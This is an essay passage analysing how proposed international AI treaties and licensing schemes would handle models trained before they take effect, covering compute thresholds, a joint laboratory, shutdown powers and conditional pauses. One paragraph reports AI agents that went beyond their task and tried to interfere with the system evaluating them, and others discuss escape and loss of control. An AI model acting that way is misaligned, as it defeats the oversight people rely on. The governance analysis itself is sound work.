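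Both of the older treaties also have explicit rules for existing weapons. The NPT allows five countries to keep theirs because they had tested a nuclear device before 1967, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to destroy theirs. Miotti and Wasil's draft follows neither example. It doesn't exempt the companies that already had large models or order them to delete the weights under supervision.

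Miotti's other writing also suggests that he wanted to stop AI at roughly the level it had already reached. *Taking Control* described the leading systems of 2023 as "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks" and called 10²⁴ FLOP "around the size of ChatGPT". If Miotti and Wasil had meant to take GPT-4 away from its users, they would probably have explained why, but they give no explanation.

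Miotti's organization, ControlAI, later proposed a US regulator without any ban on possession. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a license to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and another to run a data center capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly a hundred H100s. Developers would also need a license to build applications on a licensed model. A university with sixteen H100s and a copy of Llama 3.1 405B could keep both without a license. If the model proved dangerous, a board could order it to be shut down, since this power also covers existing models. The proposal is for a national licensing law rather than a treaty, so it is only weak evidence of what Miotti wanted in 2023.

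If states ratified the 2023 text unchanged, the drafters' intentions would probably not matter much. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires judges to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Judges may use the drafting history to confirm that meaning, but they may use it to determine the meaning only if the words are unclear or lead to an absurd or unreasonable result. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nearly all the other articles concern development, and that outlawing a popular product on 30 days' notice without mentioning it would be unreasonable. The other side could reply that "possession" is a clear word and that weapons treaties do make people give things up. The second argument is better, and states that wanted to keep their existing models would be wise to delete the word before signing.

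## Proposals to reserve the largest models for one international laboratory

Several proposals from 2023 and 2024 would allow one jointly run laboratory to work with models above the threshold, which Miotti and Wasil's agency could not do. Companies could still develop smaller models, sometimes under supervision, but only the laboratory could build larger ones. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.) Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would set up a similar laboratory. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) would too, but it bases the threshold on estimated risk instead of compute.

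Hausenloy and colleagues want a single laboratory for two reasons. First, a model can become much more capable during training, so they want constant supervision and the ability to stop a run partway through, whereas many other proposals rely on testing a model after its developer has built it. Second, they think competition favors unsafe systems, because a model becomes more useful and easier to sell when its developer gives it more computing power and connects it to the internet. A laboratory without rivals would be free to use slower and safer methods.

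States that gave one laboratory a monopoly on building large models would still have to decide what to do with models that companies had already built. They could leave these models alone, license their use, transfer them to the laboratory or shut them down.

### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a global moratorium on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP by anyone except MAGIC. Member states would order cloud-computing providers, which almost all AI companies use, to prevent larger runs. They argue that this should need little new monitoring within each country because the providers already track the size of training runs for their own business. A provider could obey by refusing new runs above the limit, without checking which finished models its customers were running.

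The paper has no rule for models that companies have already trained, but two phrases could affect them. One calls for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else". In nuclear policy, nonproliferation means keeping weapons from spreading to new owners, so a treaty based on this phrase might stop OpenAI from selling or publishing GPT-4's weights but let it keep them. The other makes MAGIC the only institution that may "conduct advanced AI research beyond a defined capability level". Read broadly, that could stop a university from studying its copy of Llama 3.1 405B. But the surrounding passages are all about building and training models, so Hausenloy and colleagues probably did not intend this.

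The MAGIC proposal's discussion of leaks suggests that the largest existing models would stay in use outside the laboratory. MAGIC might find ways to get the same abilities from smaller models. If it released these techniques worldwide, people might apply them to "the largest models currently available" and make those models much more capable. The proposal therefore recommends that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

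If states turned the paper into a treaty without adding anything, companies could keep, run and host their old models. International courts do not presume limits on what a state may allow, a principle set out by the Permanent Court of International Justice in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Montreal Protocol, one of the paper's precedents, similarly phased out the production of chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but did not make people throw away refrigerators that already contained them.

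### The kill switch in *Taking Control*

In *Taking Control*, Miotti gives MAGIC more power over finished models. MAGIC would set the compute thresholds, certify the national regulators that supervise mid-sized models, and maintain a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model from use in an emergency. The proposal includes practice drills for withdrawing a model, which suggests that Miotti expected companies to keep hosting models after MAGIC existed, though these might only be models below 10²⁴ FLOP.

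The main ban again concerns development, which only MAGIC could carry out above 10²⁴ FLOP. If "development" has its usual meaning, OpenAI could have kept selling access to GPT-4 until regulators decided there was an emergency. The paper does not say whether the company would get the model back afterwards. In a drill the interruption lasts only a few minutes, but a real emergency might have no obvious end, since nobody can withdraw a dangerous prompting technique once it is public.

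A separate rule on safety evidence could restrict existing models much more. Companies would have to show that critical systems are safe before building them and releasing them to the public. They might show, for example, that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions, that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti admits that AI experts do not yet know how to provide such evidence. If companies also needed it to keep offering models they had already released, they would have to take every model the rule covers offline.

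The rule more naturally reads as applying only to new systems, since companies must provide the evidence "ahead of developing and deploying them". The companion treaty sets the lower threshold at 10²¹ FLOP, so a company would need evidence that nobody can yet supply before training a model with a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. Oddly, GPT-4 itself would stay on sale without such evidence. A transitional clause could fix this by giving owners of old models a few years to meet the same standard, but if the science did not improve in that time, they would have to shut those models down.

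### Bilge's treaty and the line above GPT-4

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a 2023 treaty proposal by Bilge that sets two compute thresholds. A Joint AI Safety Laboratory would "develop" models above 10²³ FLOP, and development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be "prohibited" for everyone. The laboratory would also study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

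The models reserved for the laboratory therefore range in training compute from a little below GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, to a little above GPT-4. Others already had many models in this range. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, so training it took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Bilge probably chose the upper line, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with GPT-4 in mind. It is about a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Most drafters choose round powers of ten, so such a specific figure suggests that he wanted to allow models of GPT-4's size but nothing much larger. This evidence is only circumstantial. The estimate could also be wrong by much more than a fifth, so GPT-4 may be above the line.

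This uncertainty would not have mattered much to OpenAI. It could not train another GPT-4 in either case, because the lower line already reserved models of that size for the laboratory. A ban on development would also let it keep running the GPT-4 it had. In practice, the upper line limits the laboratory, which could build a model about as large as the best public model of 2023 but nothing larger.

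Llama 3.1 405B is above the upper limit, so the laboratory could not build a model that large, even though any university with sixteen H100s could download and run one. The laboratory could presumably download it too. If further training counts as development, though, its researchers could study the model's behavior but not retrain it to make it safer. An exception for safety work on existing models would solve this, if someone other than the laboratory decided what counted as safety work.

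An open letter with a similar design, *Urging an International AI Treaty* (2023), covers the use of finished models in more detail. Its signatories want compute thresholds that fall over time, a joint laboratory modeled on the European particle physics center CERN, and "Safe APIs". These APIs would give people access to safe models whose capabilities stay within estimated limits, which should reduce the incentive to race. Existing models could be offered this way if they passed the safety test. A model that failed would presumably lose its API, but its owner could keep the weights and use them privately unless another treaty rule forbade it.

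### Licenses and shutdowns in *A Narrow Path*

Miotti and Bilge later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) together with Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws against AI that people cannot control, then build international institutions, including GUARD, a joint research project on alignment. Scientists would lay the foundations for very powerful AI under human control only after that. National regulators would therefore deal with existing models long before an international laboratory had much influence over them.

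The plan describes its first phase as preventing "development", but it also restricts deployment. A company could deploy a system only if it had a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system will not cause particular kinds of harm. Cloud providers would need a way to shut systems down. Regulators could stop whole projects, revoke licenses permanently and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. An AI company's model weights are among its most valuable assets, but auctioning them would pass a dangerous model to a new owner, so the regulator would need to delete them before the sale.

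ControlAI wrote policy briefs to turn the plan into national law, as its *Direct Institutional Plan* explains. The brief on a new regulator proposes several prohibitions as well as licenses, and the prohibitions would affect existing models more.

| Rule in ControlAI's brief | What it covers | Effect on a model trained before the law |
|---|---|---|
| Training license | Training a model above 10²⁵ FLOP | None, unless the owner trains it further |
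| Compute license | Cloud providers and data centers above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Large-scale hosting needs a licensed site that checks its customers |
| Application license | Applications built on a licensed model | Unclear, because the model never had a training license |
| Safety case | Development and deployment | The owner needs a safety case to go on offering it |
| Ban on AI that improves AI | Using one system to develop another | Nobody may use it this way |
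| Shutdown order | Models and applications | The regulator's board can take it out of service |

The application license is meant to keep modified models safe, and approval is automatic for applications that do not make a model significantly more capable. But the rule covers only licensed models, so a company building on Llama 3.1 405B could argue that it needed no application license, because Meta never had a license to train that model. Taken literally, the brief would then require more paperwork for an application built on a new model that had passed every check than for one built on Llama. Regulators could close this gap by treating old models as licensed from the day the law began, or by making their owners apply for licenses.

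The prohibitions apply to models of any size, and several apply no matter when training ended. One is that a system must not be *able* to escape from its designated environment. If an old model could do this, its owner would be in breach, however long the model had been on sale. The regulator could revoke the license, delete the system and seek criminal charges. Of all the proposals for a joint laboratory, this plan and its briefs set out the clearest powers to remove a model already in use.

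In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI also wants companies to demonstrate that an AI will not use forbidden capabilities "before they run it". "Run" is broader than "develop" or "release". It could cover a model that a company uses only internally, as well as an old model the first time a company runs it under the new law. Because the duty falls on companies, a university with its own copy would probably be exempt.

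These powers are useful only if regulators are willing to use them. One critic of the plan doubted that Chinese regulators would be independent enough. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, local officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until the central government sent its own inspectors. The critic worried mainly about new training, but an order to shut down an existing model could meet more resistance than a refused license, because it would take away a product that customers already use. American officials would face a similar problem with popular American models.

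### Handing models over

Neither Hausenloy and colleagues nor Miotti would make companies transfer their models to MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin by experimenting with models at GPT-4's level, but the laboratory could obtain one without such a rule by paying for a copy or training its own. At the chip speeds and prices that Scher and colleagues assume, training a model of GPT-4's size in three months would take about 2,700 H100s, costing about $84 million. A consortium that included the United States and China could easily afford this.

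Giving MAGIC a copy of GPT-4's weights would not create a monopoly, because OpenAI would still have the original. States would also have to order OpenAI to delete its own copies. The public would then lose access to GPT-4, because MAGIC would keep its systems isolated from the internet.

The United States proposed a similar monopoly for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first. This disagreement over the order of steps was one reason the two sides never reached a deal, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A country without leading AI models might similarly refuse to give up training them while American companies kept theirs, and those companies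 would not want to delete their models before they could see that other countries had stopped training.

### Whether the laboratory should have an exemption

One reader objected to exempting MAGIC from the 2023 treaty because dangerous AI is equally dangerous whoever builds it. The reader also made the political argument that people can accept a rule with no exceptions, even for national security or a cure for cancer, if the alternative is that everyone dies. They are much less likely, the reader argued, to accept that a technology is too dangerous for them but safe enough for a more responsible group.

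Hausenloy and colleagues do not think MAGIC could rely on good intentions or guards alone, so they propose that it work differently from a company. It would first try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models, and if it could not prove safety, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Miotti adds that the global cap would let researchers do this without a race, and that researchers and world leaders would both need convincing evidence before MAGIC built powerful systems.

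This is a good reply for the first stage, since a model like GPT-4 adds very little danger in an isolated laboratory while companies still host the original. It is weaker for the second stage, when MAGIC would build models beyond anything that exists. MAGIC would then develop the most powerful systems, judge whether they were safe and set the thresholds for everyone else, and strict secrecy would make its mistakes hard for outsiders to notice. Having no rivals would remove one reason to take risks, but MAGIC could still be under pressure from member states waiting for the medical and economic benefits that had persuaded them to join.

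Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge some of these drawbacks. They expect that a variety of research groups would make faster progress on safety than a single laboratory. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction. The laboratories could check one another's work, but a model could leak from more places, and the laboratories might begin to compete.

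Bilge's upper line addresses the objection better because it also limits the laboratory. However, a fixed limit would weaken as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, then after three years the laboratory could use 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to build a model that would have taken about 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the original methods. To keep the same limit on ability, states would have to lower the line to about 9 × 10²³ FLOP by then. The laboratory's own earlier models would be above the new line, so the treaty would need a rule for existing models even if every company had already deleted its own.

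## Designs for an international AI agency

States could give an agency the power to deal with old models one at a time instead of writing a rule for them into the treaty. Three proposals from 2023 and 2024 rely mainly on an international body that inspects, licenses or certifies. Whether that body could act on an existing model depends on what its powers cover. An agency that only approves training runs can do nothing about a run that has ended. An agency with powers over models can examine an old model as easily as a new one, without a transitional clause. An agency that judges states affects existing models only through the laws it expects those states to pass.

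### An inspector for superintelligence

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements.

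All of these powers apply to finished models, and a limit on deployment could hardly apply to anything else. They do not include the power to stop a training run. Computing power matters mainly as a possible threshold and as something to track, which the three men thought might make the scheme workable.

The agency would have authority over "any effort above a certain capability" or compute threshold. An effort is presumably a company or project trying to build superintelligence. Once an effort crossed the threshold, the agency could inspect its old models as well as its new ones. A university running a downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B is not an effort in this sense, and a company that hosts other people's models without training any probably isn't either.

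Altman, Brockman and Sutskever left the systems of 2023 out of the scheme because the risks seemed similar to those of other internet technologies. GPT-4 was therefore exempt because of its limited capabilities rather than its age. They did not say where the threshold should be, but a model already above it when the agency opened would have no claim to an exemption. Models have become far more capable since 2023, so an agency of this kind founded today might have several to inspect immediately.

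They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. This would not restrict existing models, since growth would be measured from the best of them.

A state that accepts full IAEA safeguards must first report all the nuclear material they cover, including material it produced years earlier. When South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors went through old production records to check that its declared stock of enriched uranium was complete. This works because removing uranium reduces the stock. A similar inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original file would still be there.

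### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. It would not certify companies or models. The scheme has five steps:

1. The IAIO sets minimum safety standards together with national regulators and companies.
2. Each state that wants a certificate puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them.
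3. The IAIO checks the state's laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified states refuse to import goods if AI from an uncertified state went into making them.
5. Certified states also stop exporting AI chips, models and products to uncertified ones.

The threat of losing access to large markets is meant to make states join and comply. In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt the trade restrictions to get its certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and a government would need to use political capital to avoid it.

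Aviation already works in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out a country's airlines if its government does not meet the safety oversight standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.

Trager and colleagues prefer national regulators to an inspectorate like the IAEA because foreign inspectors might learn a company's secrets. This matters particularly for finished models, since an inspector with full access to the weights could copy the whole product.

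The scheme covers only civilian AI, but it defines the term in two ways. Under the first definition, AI is military if the state had it built for military or intelligence purposes. Under the second, it depends on how people use the technology. The definitions conflict when an army starts using an existing commercial model. An army's copy of GPT-4, for example, would be civilian under the first definition but military, and therefore outside the scheme, under the second.

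### Licensing a model that already exists

The IAIO could require certified states to introduce three kinds of license. The first covers the "Development and Deployment" of models above a threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. They include deployment because regulators may not be able to prevent all unauthorized use of a model once it exists. They also say a trained model is harder to contain, so they want rules in place before training starts.

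Existing models fit this license poorly, because a developer must describe the training method, data and hardware before creating the system, and the regulator must be able to check that the training took place on that hardware. OpenAI could submit its records for GPT-4 only after having trained the model, and the regulator could check them only if someone had kept the right logs. On a strict reading, no existing model above 10²⁴ FLOP could qualify, and companies would have to stop deploying all such models. The regulator would more likely accept late paperwork and test the finished model.

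Regulators would also require security measures against forbidden fine-tuning and unauthorized copying of the weights. Nobody can provide these for Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone may already have downloaded its weights. States would have to waive the requirement for open-weight models or refuse them a license.

The second license is for companies that train models above a certain size, so a company that only hosts old models would not need it. The third is for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These centers could not sell computing power to unlicensed AI companies or for unlicensed projects, and they would have to report customers who used frontier models for high-risk purposes. Large commercial clouds might therefore stop hosting an old model that has no license. A university with its own sixteen H100s would be far below the chip limit and could keep running it.

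### An old model from an uncertified state

Suppose the United States had a certificate and China did not, and an American software company had built a product on DeepSeek-V3, which is above the suggested threshold.

The import rule would require any AI used in developing a product to have been "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". DeepSeek trained V3 in China, so other certified states would have to refuse to import the American product. The company could not sell it at home either, because Trager and colleagues would apply the same test to sales. But neither rule would stop a university from using a copy of V3 it had already downloaded, since it would not be importing or selling anything.

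The rule does not specify when the state must have been certified. No state would have a certificate before the IAIO opened, so what happens to every existing model depends on that date.

| Model | If the state needed a certificate during training | If the state needs one now |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the United States certified | Barred | Allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3, with China uncertified | Barred | Barred |
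| DeepSeek-V3, after China gets a certificate | Still barred | Allowed |
| A later American model, after the United States loses its certificate | Allowed | Barred |

The first reading would close the market to products built on any existing model, wherever it came from. The second is more practical, but it would suddenly make V3 acceptable without any change to the model. It would also make trade in products built on old models depend on politics. If a state lost its certificate, hospitals and businesses abroad would have to stop buying products built on its models, even if the developers had followed every rule.

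When the American aviation regulator downgrades a country, that country's airlines may normally keep their existing services to the United States under closer supervision, but they may not add new ones. Certified states could adopt a similar compromise, letting companies keep selling existing products built on V3 while refusing new ones.

The second reading might also cause trouble under trade law, which forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries. China could point out that OpenAI trained GPT-4 without any IAIO standards, just as DeepSeek trained V3, but only V3 was barred. Trager and colleagues think the exceptions for safety and national security would permit their restrictions, and that these exceptions arguably cover how a product was made as well as the product itself. They may be right, but the argument is easier to make for new models, whose developers could have followed the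 standards.

Scholefield and colleagues say government institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country, so they would have to trust one another's results. But DeepSeek published V3's weights, so an American institute could test it as thoroughly as it liked without asking China. A rule that judges models by their home state would bar V3 because DeepSeek trained it in China, even though foreign regulators can examine it much more freely than they can examine GPT-4.

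The export rule has less effect on models that have already spread. Certified states could stop companies from sending new weights to uncertified states, and perhaps from serving customers there over the internet, but they could not recall the copies of Llama that people in those countries already have.

### Sorting models by risk

An agency with direct powers over models would not need to know where a developer had trained them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes models, along with data and computing power, among the things an international body could "manage or monitor". The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* goes much further and would sort "existing or proposed AI models" into four tiers.

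A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The tiers belong to a proposed protocol on AI safety. A scientific commission would assess each type of model, a political council would decide how much risk to accept, and an agency would set standards and monitor states.

| Tier | Rule | Effect on an existing model |
|---|---|---|
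| Negligible risk | No common restrictions | None, apart from national law |
| Manageable risk | Developers and users need a license | Its owner and users must get licenses or stop |
| Tolerable risk | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run it | Companies must stop running it |
| Unacceptable risk | Prohibited until adequate safeguards exist | Everyone must stop using it |

The wording for the highest tier is inconsistent. Its description bars only development, which would let companies keep running a model they had already trained. But a separate obligation forbids states to allow the "development or use" of any system that poses an unacceptable risk, which would rule out running the model. No tier has a rule on holding weights, so a company could switch off a prohibited model, keep its weights and wait for safety methods to improve.

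A second-tier license could require developers and users to protect a model's weights against determined thieves. But a company that only stored a prohibited model would be neither developing nor using it, so it might not need a license. Taken literally, the rules would then protect moderately risky models better than the most dangerous ones. The agency could correct this by setting a security standard for stored weights.

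The third tier leaves a similar gap. Only the laboratory would be allowed to run the model, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues do not say how the laboratory would get a copy from the developer or whether the developer would have to delete its own.

### Which tier an old model would belong to

The commission would test what a model can do, and supplement those tests with rough indicators such as training compute and parameter count. If scientists disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range. For example, if experts put the yearly risk of a catastrophe from a model at between one in a million and one in a thousand, regulators would assume one in a thousand.

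Existing models have a track record, which new ones lack. Companies and universities have used Llama 3.1 405B since July 2024 without causing a global catastrophe. But this is weak evidence about very rare events. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a guide. A reactor's chance of severe core damage must typically be below one in 10,000 a year. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a model met this standard would take about 30,000 years of use without a catastrophe, if experience were the only evidence. With 60 equally risky models in use at once, it would still take 500 years.

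Tests can help more, at least with weak models. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. The commission could therefore clear many older models fairly quickly. Stronger models would be harder to place, and the rule about cautious estimates would tend to push them into a higher tier.

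The commission would keep updating its assessments, whereas PauseAI's agency would apparently check a model only once, before release. If someone published a post-training method that made Llama much more dangerous, the commission could move it from the second tier to the third, and every company and university using it would have to stop. The commission could also move a model to a less restrictive tier if safety research progressed. Reassessment solves the problem of models that turn out to be more dangerous than they first seemed, but the proposal gives users no time to find a replacement.

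Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want restrictions to be proportionate, and want the world to accept global risks only where the benefits justify them. This would favor models already in wide use, because a hospital that uses one can show what it would lose, while the benefits of a new model can only be predicted. It would also give companies a reason to get their models into as many hospitals as possible before the protocol took effect.

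The tiers might not bind anyone for a long time. States would first agree on a convention containing only general aims and procedures, and the tiers would take effect only once a protocol entered into force. A small group of states could adopt the protocol first, but users in those states might then turn to models hosted elsewhere.

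## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has proposed two versions of a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which states would sign now but which would restrict nothing until AI becomes more dangerous. In both, a pause starts when public testing bodies judge that AI has become too dangerous, or nearly so. The pause stops training or development, but neither version has a rule for the dangerous model itself.

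### If-then commitments

Otto Barten, the observatory's director, set out the first version in *Time* in November 2024. He built on a paper in *Science* in which Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if someone finds particular dangerous abilities in an AI system. For example, a company might promise that if its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without better safeguards.

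Barten's main concern was loss of control, in which nobody can stop an AI system from pursuing harmful goals. He wanted states, including at least the United States and China, to promise one another that they would "halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to this point. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models in several countries, would decide when that had happened.

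The halt would apply to every company in those countries, but only to training. Barten wrote that all current AI was "far below loss of control level" and would therefore be unaffected. Like the agency that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed, the treaty would exempt existing models because they were weak, regardless of when they were trained. A model released in 2026 might not be weak enough to be exempt. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) mentions an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, in which AI agents went beyond their task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If an institute judged such a model too close to loss of control, states would have to halt unsafe training, but the owner could keep running the model.

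Companies could still develop general-purpose AI if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of their model was below, say, 0.002 percent a year. A yearly figure makes sense only for a model that somebody keeps or runs, because training ends after a few months. The limit applies to each model separately, so the total risk grows as old models stay in use. If 60 models each independently carried the maximum risk, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 0.12 percent a year.

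### The 2025 version

Scholefield and colleagues, who include Barten, turned the idea into a list of treaty provisions. The safety institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it when necessary. Public bodies would audit each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Developers would also need audits of their security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or loss of control, states would have to ensure that "its development is paused".

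The word "its" makes this pause much narrower than the one in Time. Suppose an institute failed a model from OpenAI while Anthropic was training a similar one. Under the 2024 version, both companies would have to stop any potentially unsafe training. Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic could continue until its own model failed an audit. OpenAI might start a new run with slightly different data and argue that this was a different model. Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, still describes the treaty as a proposal to "pause AI", so the drafters may have wanted the broader pause.

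The Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory. This avoids the objection to MAGIC's exemption, but it also leaves no laboratory to take over a model after its developer has to stop, so the model would stay with the company that built it.

### What happens to a model that fails

Auditors can only test a model that already exists. During training, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and each checkpoint is a working model that its owner can run.

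Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an audit after every 10²⁶ FLOP. The model passes the first two audits and fails the third. The company stops, but it has a checkpoint trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The dangerous ability may have appeared at any time since the second audit, and the company may have been using the model in its own research throughout.

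| Act | What the 2025 provisions require | What the company may do with the failed model |
|---|---|---|
| Train it further | States must ensure a pause | Nothing, until someone lifts the pause |
| Delete it | Nothing | Keep every checkpoint |
| Secure it | Security audits for all developers above the threshold | Store it under the same rules as before the test |
| Run it | Nothing | Use it internally, even to help design a successor |
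| Host it | Nothing | Offer it to customers, or leave it on sale |
| Transfer or publish it | Nothing | Sell the weights or put them online |

Scholefield and colleagues attach only one consequence to a failed audit, a pause in development. They surely would not want a company to release a model that had just failed, but a company facing large losses would have a strong incentive to insist on the exact wording, which does not ban release. They wrote recommendations rather than finished treaty text, and a treaty could base a ban on release on their statement that institutes should be convinced a model poses no unacceptable risk.

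Security is the most surprising omission, because the paper explains that thieves who obtain a model's weights could remove its safety filters and make it more dangerous. The general security audits would help, but a company might pass an audit designed for ordinary commercial models and then find that it was storing a much more dangerous one. A failed test would be an obvious time to require stronger protection.

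The pause may also stop the company from fixing the model, because developers often correct dangerous behavior through post-training. The provisions do not specify what evidence would end the pause or whether an institute could approve corrective training in the meantime.

Deleting the model at once would not necessarily be better, because researchers need to find out why it failed and institutes may want to check one another's results. A sensible rule would forbid release and ordinary use, require strict security, and let the institutes approve particular experiments. The owner of a model already on sale would also have to withdraw it.

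### Models finished before the treaty

The 2025 provisions require audits "for models above the threshold", which could include models that companies have already finished. But the evaluations are supposed to take place during development, so an institute might never test a finished model such as GPT-4. If it did and found an unacceptable risk, pausing development would not affect OpenAI's existing service.

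A university that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would need an audit if fine-tuning counted as developing a model above the threshold, and a failed audit would stop the work. If the university used the model unchanged, it would probably have no duties, since the security and governance audits apply to developers. Its cloud provider might have to report the computing power it used, but the paper gives nobody the authority to stop a finished model in response.

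A lower threshold would bring more old models within the rules. The institutes could then audit those models, but would need a separate power to stop people from using them.

### Coordinated pausing among developers

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an earlier scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It works as follows:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
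2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development activities.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyze the dangerous capability and put safety measures in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet particular safety thresholds.

Developers could do this voluntarily, by contract, under a shared auditor or because the law required it. In each case a failed test also affects competitors, which closes the loophole in the 2025 treaty that would let Anthropic continue after OpenAI failed. Alaga and Schuett also make resuming depend on safety measures, whereas Scholefield and colleagues leave open how the pause would end.

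The scheme is less clear about finished models. "Research and development" would cover further training and probably experiments on the failed model, but it does not normally include selling access to a product. But Scholefield and colleagues cite the scheme among proposals in which test results determine whether a model may be "further developed or deployed". If that is right, a developer could not release a model after it failed. It is harder to say whether a developer would have to withdraw a model already on sale, because a pause in research and development would not require it.

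Companies' own if-then policies, known as responsible scaling policies, give more weight to release than the treaty does. In *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), a podcast interview, Barten explains that he combined these policies with the idea of a treaty. He finds it somewhat unclear what companies have committed to, but thinks they would at least not release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or cause loss of control. His treaty turns the companies' tests into a duty to pause development but does not repeat the promise about release.

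### When to lift a limit

A treaty that provides for a pause should specify when the pause ends as well as what triggers it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks when states should relax a limit on AI. His example is a cap on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues propose. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed but a few weaker AI powers have not. He calls any requirement for raising the cap a relaxation condition.

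Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or let individual states leave.

His own recommendation has several parts:

- The agreement runs for five years.
- During that time, states set up a new organization to propose relaxation conditions.
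- The conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change.
- If states cannot agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.
- A state may withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

He chose four months because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one, the signatories could leave in time to stay ahead.

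Finke has no separate rule for existing models. He thinks people could probably go on deploying AI systems "at least as powerful as those available today", and he would use their safety record to help decide whether to raise the cap. If they caused many harmful incidents, he thinks states should be slower to raise it. He considers an absence of incidents only weak evidence for raising it, because the next models might be much more dangerous. He also warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately.

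Existing models could also help researchers meet the relaxation conditions. One of his example conditions would require a model above a certain level of ability that produces no harmful output when skilled testers attack it. Researchers would need fairly strong models to practice on while developing the safeguards, and a ban on possession would deny them those models.

However, five years is a long time to leave strong models in use. Finke accepts that models would keep improving under a compute cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, five years of progress would have the same effect as using about 240 times as much compute. He also worries that developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend the final years preparing to expand. They could use existing models for much of that preparation unless the agreement restricted the models' use in AI research.

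Finke mentions that states could instead restrict systems directly by what they can do, for instance whether they can copy themselves without help. Such a rule would treat old and new models alike, because it could apply on the first day to any model with that ability. He still prefers compute limits with relaxation conditions, partly because nobody knows how to define levels of ability so that developers cannot evade the limits.

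### The case for waiting, and the risk of waiting too long

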